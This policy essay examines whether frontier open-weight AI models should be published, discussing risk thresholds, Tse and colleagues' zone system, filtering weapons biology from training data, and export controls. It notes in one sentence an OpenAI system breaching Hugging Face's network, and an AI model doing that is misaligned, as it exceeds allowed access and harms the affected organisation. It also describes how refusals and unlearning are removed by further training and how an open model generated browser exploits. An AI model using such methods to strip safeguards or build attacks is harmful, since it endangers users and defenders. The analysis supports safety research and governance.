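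Publishing a model's weights affects some of the lines more than others. The line on power-seeking concerns how a system behaves. Training a closed model to behave well may be enough, but anyone who has the weights can train the model to behave differently. The lines on replication and cyberattacks concern what a system can do, so a model with the ability is over the line even if it refuses every request. This makes these lines more useful for judging whether weights are safe to publish.

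The cyberattack line is also narrow, because it covers only attacks that an AI system carries out by itself. A model that guided thousands of criminals through break-ins would not cross it. The signatories also didn't say how large a loss counts as "serious". Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, and a reader could argue that it has crossed the line or that it is still far from it.

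### London's thresholds and biosafety levels

The London signatories did not say what level of hacking capability should trigger the testing and delays they called for. A developer also cannot know whether a model has reached that level without testing it. Presumably every new frontier model would get a quick test, and those that did well would get a longer one.

The recommendations imply at least two levels. At the lower level, the developer tests the model, fixes what it can and may then publish the weights. At the higher level, the signatories demand identity checks, which rule out publication.

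For biology, they proposed tiers of oversight modelled on the four biosafety levels for laboratories. At the lowest level, staff work at an open bench with microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, and at the highest they wear sealed suits to handle viruses such as Ebola. In the AI version, government bodies would get early access to models that might give dangerous help, so that important judgements "are not left to developers alone", according to the text Tsinghua University posted. The signatories wanted these bodies to measure help for experts and non-experts separately. This makes sense because a clear explanation of basic methods may help a beginner but not a virologist.

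The comparison with laboratories fits closed models better than open ones. Biosafety levels require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. Published weights have no such containment, so a model at the AI equivalent of the highest level would have to stay closed. The signatories did not say this explicitly.

They are also concerned about genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. They point out that these models have already generated viable new organisms. Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework for open weights covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to a developer who published a specialised biological model. The signatories also asked governments to keep the most worrying pathogen datasets from people who would train models on them. If such data were public, someone could use it to add dangerous knowledge to a model that was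 harmless when released.

### Red lines, yellow lines and the AI-45° Law

The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set out a more detailed system in their general *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which reached version 2.0 in July 2026. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model reaches it must strengthen its safety measures. Version 2.0 has red lines for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Persuasion was not among the five Beijing red lines.

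Nobody can test a model for an outcome, such as the widespread disruption in the laboratory's red line for self-replication, before it happens. Liu and colleagues, who applied version 1.0 in July 2025, therefore worked backwards from unacceptable outcomes to concrete scenarios that could lead to them. They asked who might bring each scenario about, in what setting and with what help from a model. They based the yellow lines on these scenarios and chose tests to show how close a model was to those lines.

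They chose the test on laboratory protocols, for example, because the ability to find mistakes in such protocols "could significantly lower technical barriers" for someone trying to make a complex biological weapon. Testers still have to judge how likely that ability is to lead to disaster.

Liu and colleagues say their work was guided by the "AI-45° Law", the principle that AI safety should improve as fast as AI capability. On a graph of safety against capability, such progress would follow a 45-degree line, and a model that became more capable without becoming safer would fall below it. But they found that newer models had lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between AI agents. The law expresses an aim, but capability and safety have no common unit, so developers have to use the red and yellow lines to decide when to stop.

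The 2025 results also show why a general framework is not enough for open weights. Most of the 18 models that Liu and colleagues tested were persuasive enough to fall in the yellow zone. Only five were closed, so at least five in that zone were open-weight. The zone called for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, but the open models' weights were already public, so nobody could control where those models ran.

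### How publication moves the lines

In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues adopt the red and yellow lines of version 2.0 but want a wider margin of safety around them. They work out how wide it should be by examining the deployment environment, the threat source, the enabling capability and societal resilience.

A model's deployment environment includes the industry, the law, the users, the connected systems and whoever supervises them. A change of environment can make a model more dangerous even if its abilities stay the same. The developer of a closed model can enforce the same conditions everywhere, but published weights may end up in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated personal project. If someone builds an altered copy into a critical system, one fault may cause others.

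The threat source is the person or thing that sets off the harm. It may be a criminal, but it may also be an employee who makes a mistake or a model that behaves in a way nobody intended. Tse and colleagues divide the people who could use a frontier open-weight model into four types:

- Ordinary users leave the weights as they are. They rely on ready-made software and on published tricks for getting past refusals.
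- Skilled developers have a single powerful machine and use public tools to fine-tune or edit a model.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model, build agents around it and improve the complete system.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computers comparable to those of a company that develops models.

A closed developer can choose which of these people get access, but publishing the weights gives it to all of them at once. The types also help each other, since ordinary users can download a model that a professional team has altered. Tse and colleagues see one limit on the danger, because the largest models need so much computing power that the risk of repurposing comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

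A senior engineer at Zhipu, now Z.AI, told Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, that publishing China's most advanced weights changes little, because most people lack the computers to use them at a scale that would threaten national security. The United States has the computers, but it also has stronger models of its own. This argument is reasonable for rival states but weaker for a criminal gang, which could do great damage to one hospital by using a rented copy for an afternoon.

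An enabling capability is something a model can do, without extra safeguards, that makes a particular harm possible. Tse and colleagues focus most on bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm. If terrorists could manage every step of a biological attack except one, a model's help with that step would matter far more than its general knowledge of biology.

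A developer may judge a closed model as it runs, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For open weights, Tse and colleagues want the developer to judge the most that a well-resourced actor could get the model to do by training it further. Ordinary tests cannot show this, because what a model does when testers ask is only the least it might do for someone who had altered it.

A model therefore becomes too dangerous to release at a lower level of capability when its weights are open. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people want to use a model to break into hospitals, and that the developer of a closed service would stop 95% of them. If the other 50 each have a 20% chance of success, we would expect 10 break-ins. If the weights are published, all 1,000 can try, so a much weaker model that gives each of them a 1% chance would also lead to about 10 break-ins.

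Societal resilience is a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. It includes strong computer security, public education about false information, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. Open weights can increase resilience because they give defenders tools to adapt. Tse and colleagues warn that this lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than open models become more capable and reach attackers. AI may also speed up defence. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 update, by Liu and colleagues, includes a system that sets attackers against defenders and patches security flaws automatically.

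A release crosses the threshold when the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability together create more risk than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge the three together instead of setting a separate test for each. So the same model could be too dangerous to publish today and acceptable in two years, once people have built better defences.

Tse and colleagues measure resilience in "the receiving society", which is hard to apply to a file that anyone can download. The London signatories noted that defences are uneven between countries. Chinese hospitals might be ready for a model that hospitals in a poorer country could not cope with, and both would face it on the same day. A developer that waited for the least prepared country might wait many years, while one that considered only its own country would put others at risk. Tse and colleagues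 do not say which society a developer should choose.

### Three zones and three levels of testing

After weighing all this, the developer places the model in one of three zones, which determines what it may do with the weights.

| Zone | Risk | Decision for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after others alter the model or remove its safeguards | Publish in full, with documentation, basic safety measures and monitoring of the effects |
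| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms reduce it | Restrict or stage the release: give access to vetted researchers and auditors, allow only certain uses, or offer a hosted service while studying whether to publish |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, where the general framework allows a closed model to be released with identity checks, filters and oversight. Those controls do not work on a private copy, so for open weights yellow means something short of full publication until the developer has reduced the risk.

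Tse and colleagues also list controlled downloads for approved users as an intermediate option. These preserve more of the benefits of openness than a hosted service does, because researchers can study the weights directly. But any recipient could pass the files on, so approving thousands of people comes close to publishing the weights.

How thoroughly a developer should test its model depends on how the model compares with the best closed models. For a more capable model, Tse and colleagues call for the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards. For one that is about equal, they recommend standard tests and shared safety guidance. Models well below the closed frontier need only simplified tests, and the industry and the open-model community can largely govern these models themselves.

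This saves effort, but it has two weaknesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind the best publicly available closed model, so it is neither level with the frontier nor obviously far below it. A model's distance from the frontier also doesn't show how dangerous it is. If the best closed models become able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, a model well below them might still give an experienced biologist real help. Light testing could miss this, and the developer would then put the model in the green zone for lack of evidence.

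The three levels are based on marginal risk. But a capability can exist in a closed model without being "cheap and accessible" to a criminal, because the developer may refuse to provide it. A fair comparison would look at how much help a criminal can get from the open model with its safeguards removed and how much they can actually get from a closed one.

### One model, two kinds of release

In an invented example, the developer of a model called Lantern measures its hacking ability on a scale from 0 to 100. For a closed service, the developer sets the yellow line at 60 and the red line at 85. For open weights, it lowers them to 45 and 70, because more people could use the model in more places and nobody could revoke their access. Tse and colleagues use no such scale, and the numbers are only illustrative.

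| | Closed service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | The developer's servers, with filters and records | Any machine in any country |
| Threat source | Customers whose accounts the developer can close | All four types of actor |
| Enabling capability | 35, with every safeguard on | 65, after a team has removed the refusals and trained the model to hack |
| Societal resilience | Hospitals can fix flaws while the developer limits access | Hospitals must be ready on the day of release |
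| Yellow and red lines | 60 and 85 | 45 and 70 |
| Zone | Green | Yellow |
| Decision | Open the service to the public | Restrict or stage the release |

The weights are the same in both columns. Lantern's developer can sell it as a service now but should not yet publish the weights. If the developer runs the service first and later decides to publish, it cannot rely on the old test results, because Tse and colleagues count a change in the type of release as a reason to test the affected parts again.

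The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A better-equipped team might get Lantern to 72, which would put it in the red zone. A developer that tests half-heartedly is therefore more likely to get the result it wants, unless outsiders check the work.

Tse and colleagues ask for both lower lines for open-weight models and a score for the altered model, which may also count one danger twice. Suppose Lantern scores 50 with its trained refusals but no outside filters. That is below the yellow line for closed models but above the one for open weights, so lowering the lines is enough to put it in the yellow zone. Scoring the altered model at 65 would also be enough, even against the closed-model line. Yet one of their reasons for lowering the lines is that more people can modify an open model, and the score of 65 already reflects modification. They do not explain how to combine the two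 adjustments, and the method chosen could determine whether a stronger model is rated yellow or red.

Six months later, hospitals may have fixed most of the flaws that Lantern is good at exploiting. If the developer then judges that society can absorb more risk and raises the yellow line for open weights to 70, Lantern's unchanged score of 65 falls in the green zone. The developer can then publish the model, though it was right to withhold it earlier.

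### Huang Li's negative list

Other Chinese scholars have proposed firmer rules. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed a three-tier scheme that would in principle keep core technology closed if it affects national security. In 2026 Huang Li, whose work is funded by a major National Social Science Fund project, called for a negative list of models that developers may not publish. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the list would cover any model whose published weights could help someone work out how to synthesise components of biological or chemical weapons, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. This is simpler than Tse and colleagues' method, because nobody has to estimate resilience or compare the model with others. But the rule on vulnerabilities is extremely broad, because people who protect computer systems also look for vulnerabilities, and any good programming model can help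 them. Read literally, the rule would probably bar every frontier open-weight model that China now produces.

### Limits without numbers

None of these texts gives a numerical limit above which a developer must keep weights closed. Tse and colleagues note that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and they cite a United Nations scientific panel that considers shared thresholds urgent. A single number would be hard to defend, since little can be learned from a test score about who will use a model or how well hospitals can protect themselves. But without a numerical limit, outsiders cannot easily show that a developer has put a model in the wrong zone.

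American companies also set their limits in words. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anthropic's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help someone cause damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic's current policy, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has reached a threshold.

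OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a model's added danger does not shrink when other companies publish dangerous models. Tse and colleagues instead compare a new model with whatever exists when it comes out, so each release can make the next one look less risky.

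OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5 reached the High threshold but treated the model as if it did. Liu and colleagues faced similar doubt about biology and chemistry in 2025 and asked for further study. Tse and colleagues want developers to report the uncertainty and take it into account, but they have no rule that a model counts as dangerous when tests are inconclusive. For a release that nobody can undo, such a rule could matter more than exactly where the threshold is set.

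The texts also differ on who decides. At the 2024 meeting in Venice, the IDAIS signatories wrote that developers must show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The London signatories wanted governments and developers to set the hacking thresholds together, while Huang would have the government set them. Tse and colleagues would leave it mainly to developers to weigh risks and benefits, with outside audits for the most capable models.

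They accept that "different actors will reach different conclusions about the same model", partly because some tolerate more risk than others. These differences are manageable for closed models, but they give the most permissive developer the final say when weights are open.

None of these texts places a released model in the red zone. Liu and colleagues found no model there in 2025, and the Fudan team based its announcement about self-replication on a much lower standard. The title of Concordia AI's August 2026 announcement does not call its "key threshold" a red line. The Chinese government has apparently not identified a red-zone model either. Webster infers from the open releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

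## What do they want done before weights are published, and who does it?

The scientists want developers and governments to do most of the safety work while a model's weights are still private. The London signatories also want a legal agreement that sets out when a developer must wait. Since they met in April 2026, two Chinese companies have published frontier models after short delays. Beijing has also proposed controls, partly for safety and partly to keep valuable technology in China.

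### Work to finish while the weights are private

The table combines the London recommendations with those of Tse and colleagues.

| Measure | Who would do it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Remove dangerous biology from the training data | The developer | Before training |
| Test what the model can do without its safeguards | The developer, outside auditors and government testers | Before publication |
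| Give defenders early access | The developer, with government support | Early enough for them to fix flaws |
| Delay the release of models with dangerous hacking abilities | Developers, at thresholds they set jointly with governments | Until they have assessed and reduced the risk |
| Widen access in stages | The developer and hosting platforms | With the weights last, or not at all |

Open-weight models have to be tested before publication, because a test is most useful when a bad result can still change the decision to release. In the text posted by Tsinghua University, the London signatories ask the leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models for hacking and biological abilities. Governments would then not have to rely on a company's claims about what its model can do.

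Tse and colleagues want testers to alter the model as a hostile user would, by retraining it on harmful examples or editing its weights. This requires the developer to give auditors full access to the model. They also want an estimate, before training begins, of how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. At that point the developer can still train a smaller model or spend more on safety.

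The signatories say voluntary commitments are not enough, but they do not otherwise explain why the delay needs a "legal compact". Irreversibility is a good reason. The authorities can order a company to switch off a closed model after it breaks a promise, but fining a company for publishing weights will not bring the files back, so the rule has to stop it beforehand. A company that keeps a voluntary promise may also lose customers to one that doesn't.

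The signatories do not say who would join the compact. The Chinese translation uses the term 法律契约 ("legal contract"), which could mean a treaty between countries or an agreement between a government and its own companies. A national agreement would be easier to reach, but people everywhere could still download weights that companies publish in other countries.

During the delay, the signatories want "validated defenders" to have early access to the model. For example, the maker of a hospital's record system could use the model to find flaws in its software and send out fixes before criminals could search for them the same way. If the fixes took longer than expected, the developer of a closed model could keep access limited, but with an open-weight model the defenders' head start ends the day the weights are published.

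Early access helps more against hacking than against biological attacks, because a software company can sometimes fix its product in days, while a vaccine against a new virus takes much longer to develop. The signatories therefore also want companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and governments to invest in detecting and containing outbreaks.

A developer can do all this during a staged release, giving access first to a few vetted testers, then through a hosted service, and publishing the weights last. It can still withdraw the model at any point before the weights are published.

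Tse and colleagues also recommend measures for after publication. Hosting platforms could check who downloads a model, and hidden marks in the weights could help investigators trace an altered copy back to the original. People can remove such marks with some effort, so these measures are more useful for investigating an attack than for preventing one.

### Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data

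For closed models, the London signatories recommend stronger refusals, identity checks and monitoring against biological misuse. For open-weight models, they recommend filtering the training data, which they call "one of the few potential mitigations" available. Further training can bring out knowledge that a model has been trained to withhold, but if filtering kept the model from learning the material, someone would have to teach it.

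In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch with and without such material. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless. One question is about which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells.

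Their filter first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 texts on the unwanted subjects. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of these terms to need a second check. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then checked whether each remaining document was about the unwanted biology. The whole filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

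For the main phase of training, the team skipped the second step and removed every document the word list had caught, about 8.4% of the total. This made dangerous material less likely to get through, but also removed some harmless biology. In one version, they used the second step during a short final phase to keep more of the harmless documents.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but much worse on the questions about dangerous biology. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than chance. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% of the original questions right, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the answer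 choices alone.

Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted biology, which took about 17 hours on two powerful processors. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Further training on harmless text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards.

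The main weakness of filtering is that a user can supply the missing information when using the model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes harmful material, kept models from using the abstracts. But no defence worked when the researchers both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

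The researchers point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is reassuring for simple questions, but less so for a frontier model that could combine dozens of papers into a plan and explain each step to a beginner. The same weakness could also help a vaccine laboratory, which could give a filtered model the papers needed for its work.

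O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on. The WMDP questions and texts, which also cover subjects other than biology, cost more than $200,000 to create, and real weapons knowledge may be harder to collect. The London signatories' request that governments protect the most worrying pathogen data is therefore more important, since a filter is less useful if an attacker can download what it removed.

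It is unclear how well the results apply to frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the study, and a model that large might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. Removing so many documents could also have side effects that standard tests miss. The signatories therefore ask developers to study how well filtering works "at production scale".

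Filtering is also unsuitable for some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Hacking ability is hard to filter out because it relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which developers want their models to have. The London signatories recommend filtering for biology only, and recommend testing, delays, access controls and stronger defences against cyberattacks.

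A developer also has to decide on filtering early, because it cannot filter data a model has already been trained on. If a test just before release shows that the model has too much dangerous knowledge, the developer would have to train a new model, keep the weights private or rely on weaker safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false biology to the training data as a further defence, but this often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions.

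### Safeguards meant to survive further training

A developer would have less need to filter training data if it could make a finished model's safeguards permanent, but nobody has managed this reliably. Even the best attempts have failed after several hundred steps of training meant to remove the safeguards.

Tse and colleagues report that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead of removing it. Researchers have reversed the effects of some of the best methods by training a model on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge.

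Other ideas are at an early stage. Developers might train a model so that its dangerous knowledge ends up in a separate part, then leave that part out of the published files, but researchers have shown this only with small models. Developers might also encrypt the weights so that they run only on hardware with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of a frontier model, and it would take away some of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

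Developers can also publish separate programs that check requests and answers for danger. Tse and colleagues think these help prevent accidents and discourage unskilled misuse, even though users can switch them off.

### How Z.AI and Moonshot released their models

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 came close to what the scientists recommend. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then gave more people access through its service and published the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. Z.AI had said it would hold the weights back for two weeks. They were available by October 22, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

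Tse and colleagues take this account from the company's own statement of August 14. They do not report what the security partners found, or whether anyone tested the model after training away its refusals. Two weeks may be enough for partners to find serious flaws in important software, but many hospitals and small companies would probably need longer to install the fixes.

Cheung and Wang write that Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and uploaded the weights on July 27, a day ahead of schedule. British and American government testers used the interval to measure the model's hacking abilities, but it is unclear whether Moonshot had planned it for that purpose. The company had announced a date for the weights in advance, which suggests that publishing them did not depend on the test results, though it may also have seen nothing in the results that justified waiting.

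K3 completed an attack on the testers' simulated network once. Under the compact that the London signatories want, Moonshot would have known beforehand whether that result required a delay. Without such a compact, a company has to judge its own model while customers are waiting for it.

### Safety and leakage in Beijing's measures

The government's main steps in 2026 address two worries to different degrees. One is that people will use AI models to cause harm, which the scientists also worry about. The other is that foreign rivals will obtain technology China wants to keep.

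| Step | Main concern | What it means for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry meetings with developers, reported in July | Leakage | No decision, but the options included a ban on public release |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 14 | Safety | Recommendations on rules, warnings and forbidden uses |
| Draft export controls, October 16 | Both | Registration, with almost automatic licences for open release |

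The ministry's July talks about limiting foreign access also covered models that companies had not yet released, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from CNAS, an American security think tank, reports that the options went as far as barring public release. Officials also suggested making the leakage or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law, as Cheung and Wang recount. These proposals suggest that officials worried mainly about leakage, though a ban on public release would also have kept dangerous models from criminals.

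At a May discussion held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court, Gu Lingyun of Peking University warned that nobody can recall published weights or trace where altered copies go. Chen Bing presented his three-tier scheme there. Core technology would stay closed, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would only have to register basic technology with the authorities. A commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained similar ideas to the public in July, but these ideas remain proposals.

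Outside analysts disagree about what might lead Beijing to impose firmer limits. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might come to see models with the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as too dangerous to release, especially openly. Some expect the Communist Party to restrict open models because dissidents could use them. Webster thinks this is unlikely, because officials already control who can reach large audiences online, and developers build some political discipline into the weights.

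The September 14 governance framework from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, is more clearly about safety. As Tse and colleagues summarize it, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and their own responsibilities, and specify forbidden uses. (Tse and colleagues cite version 3.0 but call it 2.0 in one passage, so some of this may come from the earlier version.) These recommendations mostly concern how to publish a model responsibly, while the London signatories' main demand for open weights is to delay the release of some models.

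China's draft export controls of October 16 combine both concerns. They would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and would restrict AI tools that help find software flaws. The Commerce Ministry warned in published answers the same day that non-state actors could use the malicious-code technology to endanger national security and people everywhere. This warning resembles the London signatories' fear of cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists.

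Other parts of the draft are about leakage. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that companies could not export large models trained on what the government classes as "core data" and would face restrictions on those trained on "important data". *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-affiliated Global Times, describes the aim as preventing the outflow of core technology. It quotes the trade scholar Cui Fan, who says the list can stop others from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced work.

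The ministry's answers favour open release. Developers who open-source AI technology would get almost automatic licences, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The government would learn who is about to publish, but a licence granted almost at once leaves little time for a safety test. The announcement that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered came within about a week of the proposal, but it does not show that anyone had tested their models.

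The ministry confirmed in answers published by Yicai that companies could still serve foreigners through apps and APIs. This suits both aims, because the customers never receive the weights. But the user's nationality matters little for a safety rule, since a criminal in China could also misuse a downloaded model.

The public could comment on the draft until November 15, and companies have had to register certain technology exports since October 16 while they wait for the final rules.

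The London statement came before all these steps, but that does not show the scientists caused them. AsiaOne reports that the abilities of Mythos had worried Beijing, and rivalry with the United States gave officials another reason to act. In September, the two governments also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. The London signatories had called such cooperation essential against cyberattacks, but once a dangerous model's weights are public, the channel can only help governments respond.

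## Does holding back weights make people safer?

Nobody can recall published weights, but that alone does not show that developers should withhold them. Withholding a model protects people only if its release would have given attackers help that they could afford to use and could not already get, and only if no rival soon publishes an equal model. Critics challenge these premises by arguing that similar models are already available, that the largest ones cost too much to run, or that rivals will publish anyway. Critics who value outside scrutiny or independence from foreign suppliers mostly argue instead that withholding sacrifices too much, even if it reduces the danger.

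### More people to find the flaws

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who signed three of the IDAIS statements, defended open source on a panel in Paris in February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, she argued that it gives people "better opportunities to detect and solve problems" and that the American giants' lack of transparency makes people nervous. Fellow panelist Yoshua Bengio, a co-founder of IDAIS, replied that open source also lets criminals misuse the technology.

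Bengio conceded that safety problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), Fu conceded that open source has risks, but found the complete opacity of some large companies' models more worrying. She presented this as the view of China's academics and companies as well as her own.

Other Chinese scholars agree with her. Tse and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Wang Zhe and Xue Lan, another IDAIS signatory, among works arguing that openness improves safety. These scholars expect people to find and fix biases and security flaws sooner with open models, and outsiders to trust test results more when many developers can check them. Tse and colleagues add that this happens only if users have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

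The argument for public scrutiny works better for ordinary software than for dangerous models. When a researcher finds a security flaw in a web browser, the maker fixes it and most users install the update. A model's ability to break into browsers can't be patched in the same way, because it is part of what makes the model a good programmer. Researchers who study the published weights can help the developer make the next model safer, but the first one remains in circulation. Developers could get some of this scrutiny earlier by giving auditors full access before release, though fewer people would examine the model and the developer might choose them.

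Open models also help people defend other systems. After an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face's network, the company's investigators used the open model GLM-5.2 because the safety filters of commercial closed models had blocked their work (MINT Research, 2026). Their requests presumably looked too much like an attacker's. A model that does not refuse such requests is useful to attackers as well as defenders, so the case supports Fu's argument but does not show that defenders gain more.

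An experiment with GLM-5.3 shows how attackers can gain more than defenders. The makers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a security fix before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) had GLM-5.3 work backwards from such fixes to the flaws they repaired. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. One attack let an attacker take files from a user's computer if the user just visited a malicious website. Defenders gain little from the same ability here, because Firefox's makers already know about the flaws and need instead to deliver updates faster.

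Scrutiny is therefore a benefit to weigh against the danger, and Fu's argument does not weaken the claim that a release is irreversible. It would be a reason to doubt the danger itself only if openness strengthened defences faster than it helped attackers.

### How much does one more release add?

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took this to mean that governments could no longer reserve powerful hacking abilities for people with good intentions. If he is right, withholding another model's weights would not make anyone safer.

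This is an argument about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what would have happened without it. Estimating it means comparing the release with what attackers can already use, most simply other open-weight models. Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026. Raschka reports that Ergo scored 323 on a general index of ability, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, available to download since November 4, scored 337. Attackers could already download a stronger model, so Ergo probably added little danger, unless it is unusually good at some harmful task that the index does not measure. Moonshot could not make the same argument for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because it was the strongest open-weight model.

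A developer in Moonshot's position has to compare its model with closed ones. Raschka measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, compared with 95 for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so it had reached 93 days by December 3.

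Researchers find a wider gap between open-weight and closed models in hacking than in general ability. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) rates GLM-5.3 the best open-weight model on its combined hacking score. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) calculates the average gap in general ability for 2026 up to late May. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of which have non-public questions.

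| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
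| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that some estimates overstate how capable open models are. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which can inflate their models' scores. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have stronger models that they have not released.

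It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking ability through most of 2025, so its later result shows a clear narrowing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's work, puts the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Some Chinese founders give gloomier estimates. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind. He may have meant China's ability to build future models more than the quality of its current ones.

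An open release could still be harmful despite these gaps, because the existence of a closed model reduces the added risk only to the extent that criminals could already get help from that model.

#### The GLM-5.3 test case

The strongest evidence that releasing weights adds little risk would be a very capable open release followed by little additional harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thought in early October that GLM-5.3 was such a case. In his view, it had reached the level of hacking ability that made Anthropic restrict Mythos in April, and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its weights came out. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become public by accident. He expected that attacks would have increased, but that this would have accelerated existing trends rather than created a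 new kind of danger.

A flood of reports of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. He also stressed that a flaw is only one step towards an attack. In the Firefox example, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

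Lambert's argument deserves weight because events could prove his claim wrong. But a month or two is a short test, and victims may not know which model an attacker used. The October reports are also ambiguous, since defenders find and report flaws in order to fix them. So far, experience with GLM-5.3 is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster. It provides little evidence about biological attacks, where a single success could matter more than hundreds of failures.

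#### Small steps and borrowed time

Small risks and small gains in ability accumulate over successive releases. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last. Every developer can truthfully say its own model makes little difference, but after ten releases the best open model is 63% more useful than at the start. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to review periodically whether the accumulated increase in capability calls for a different threshold.

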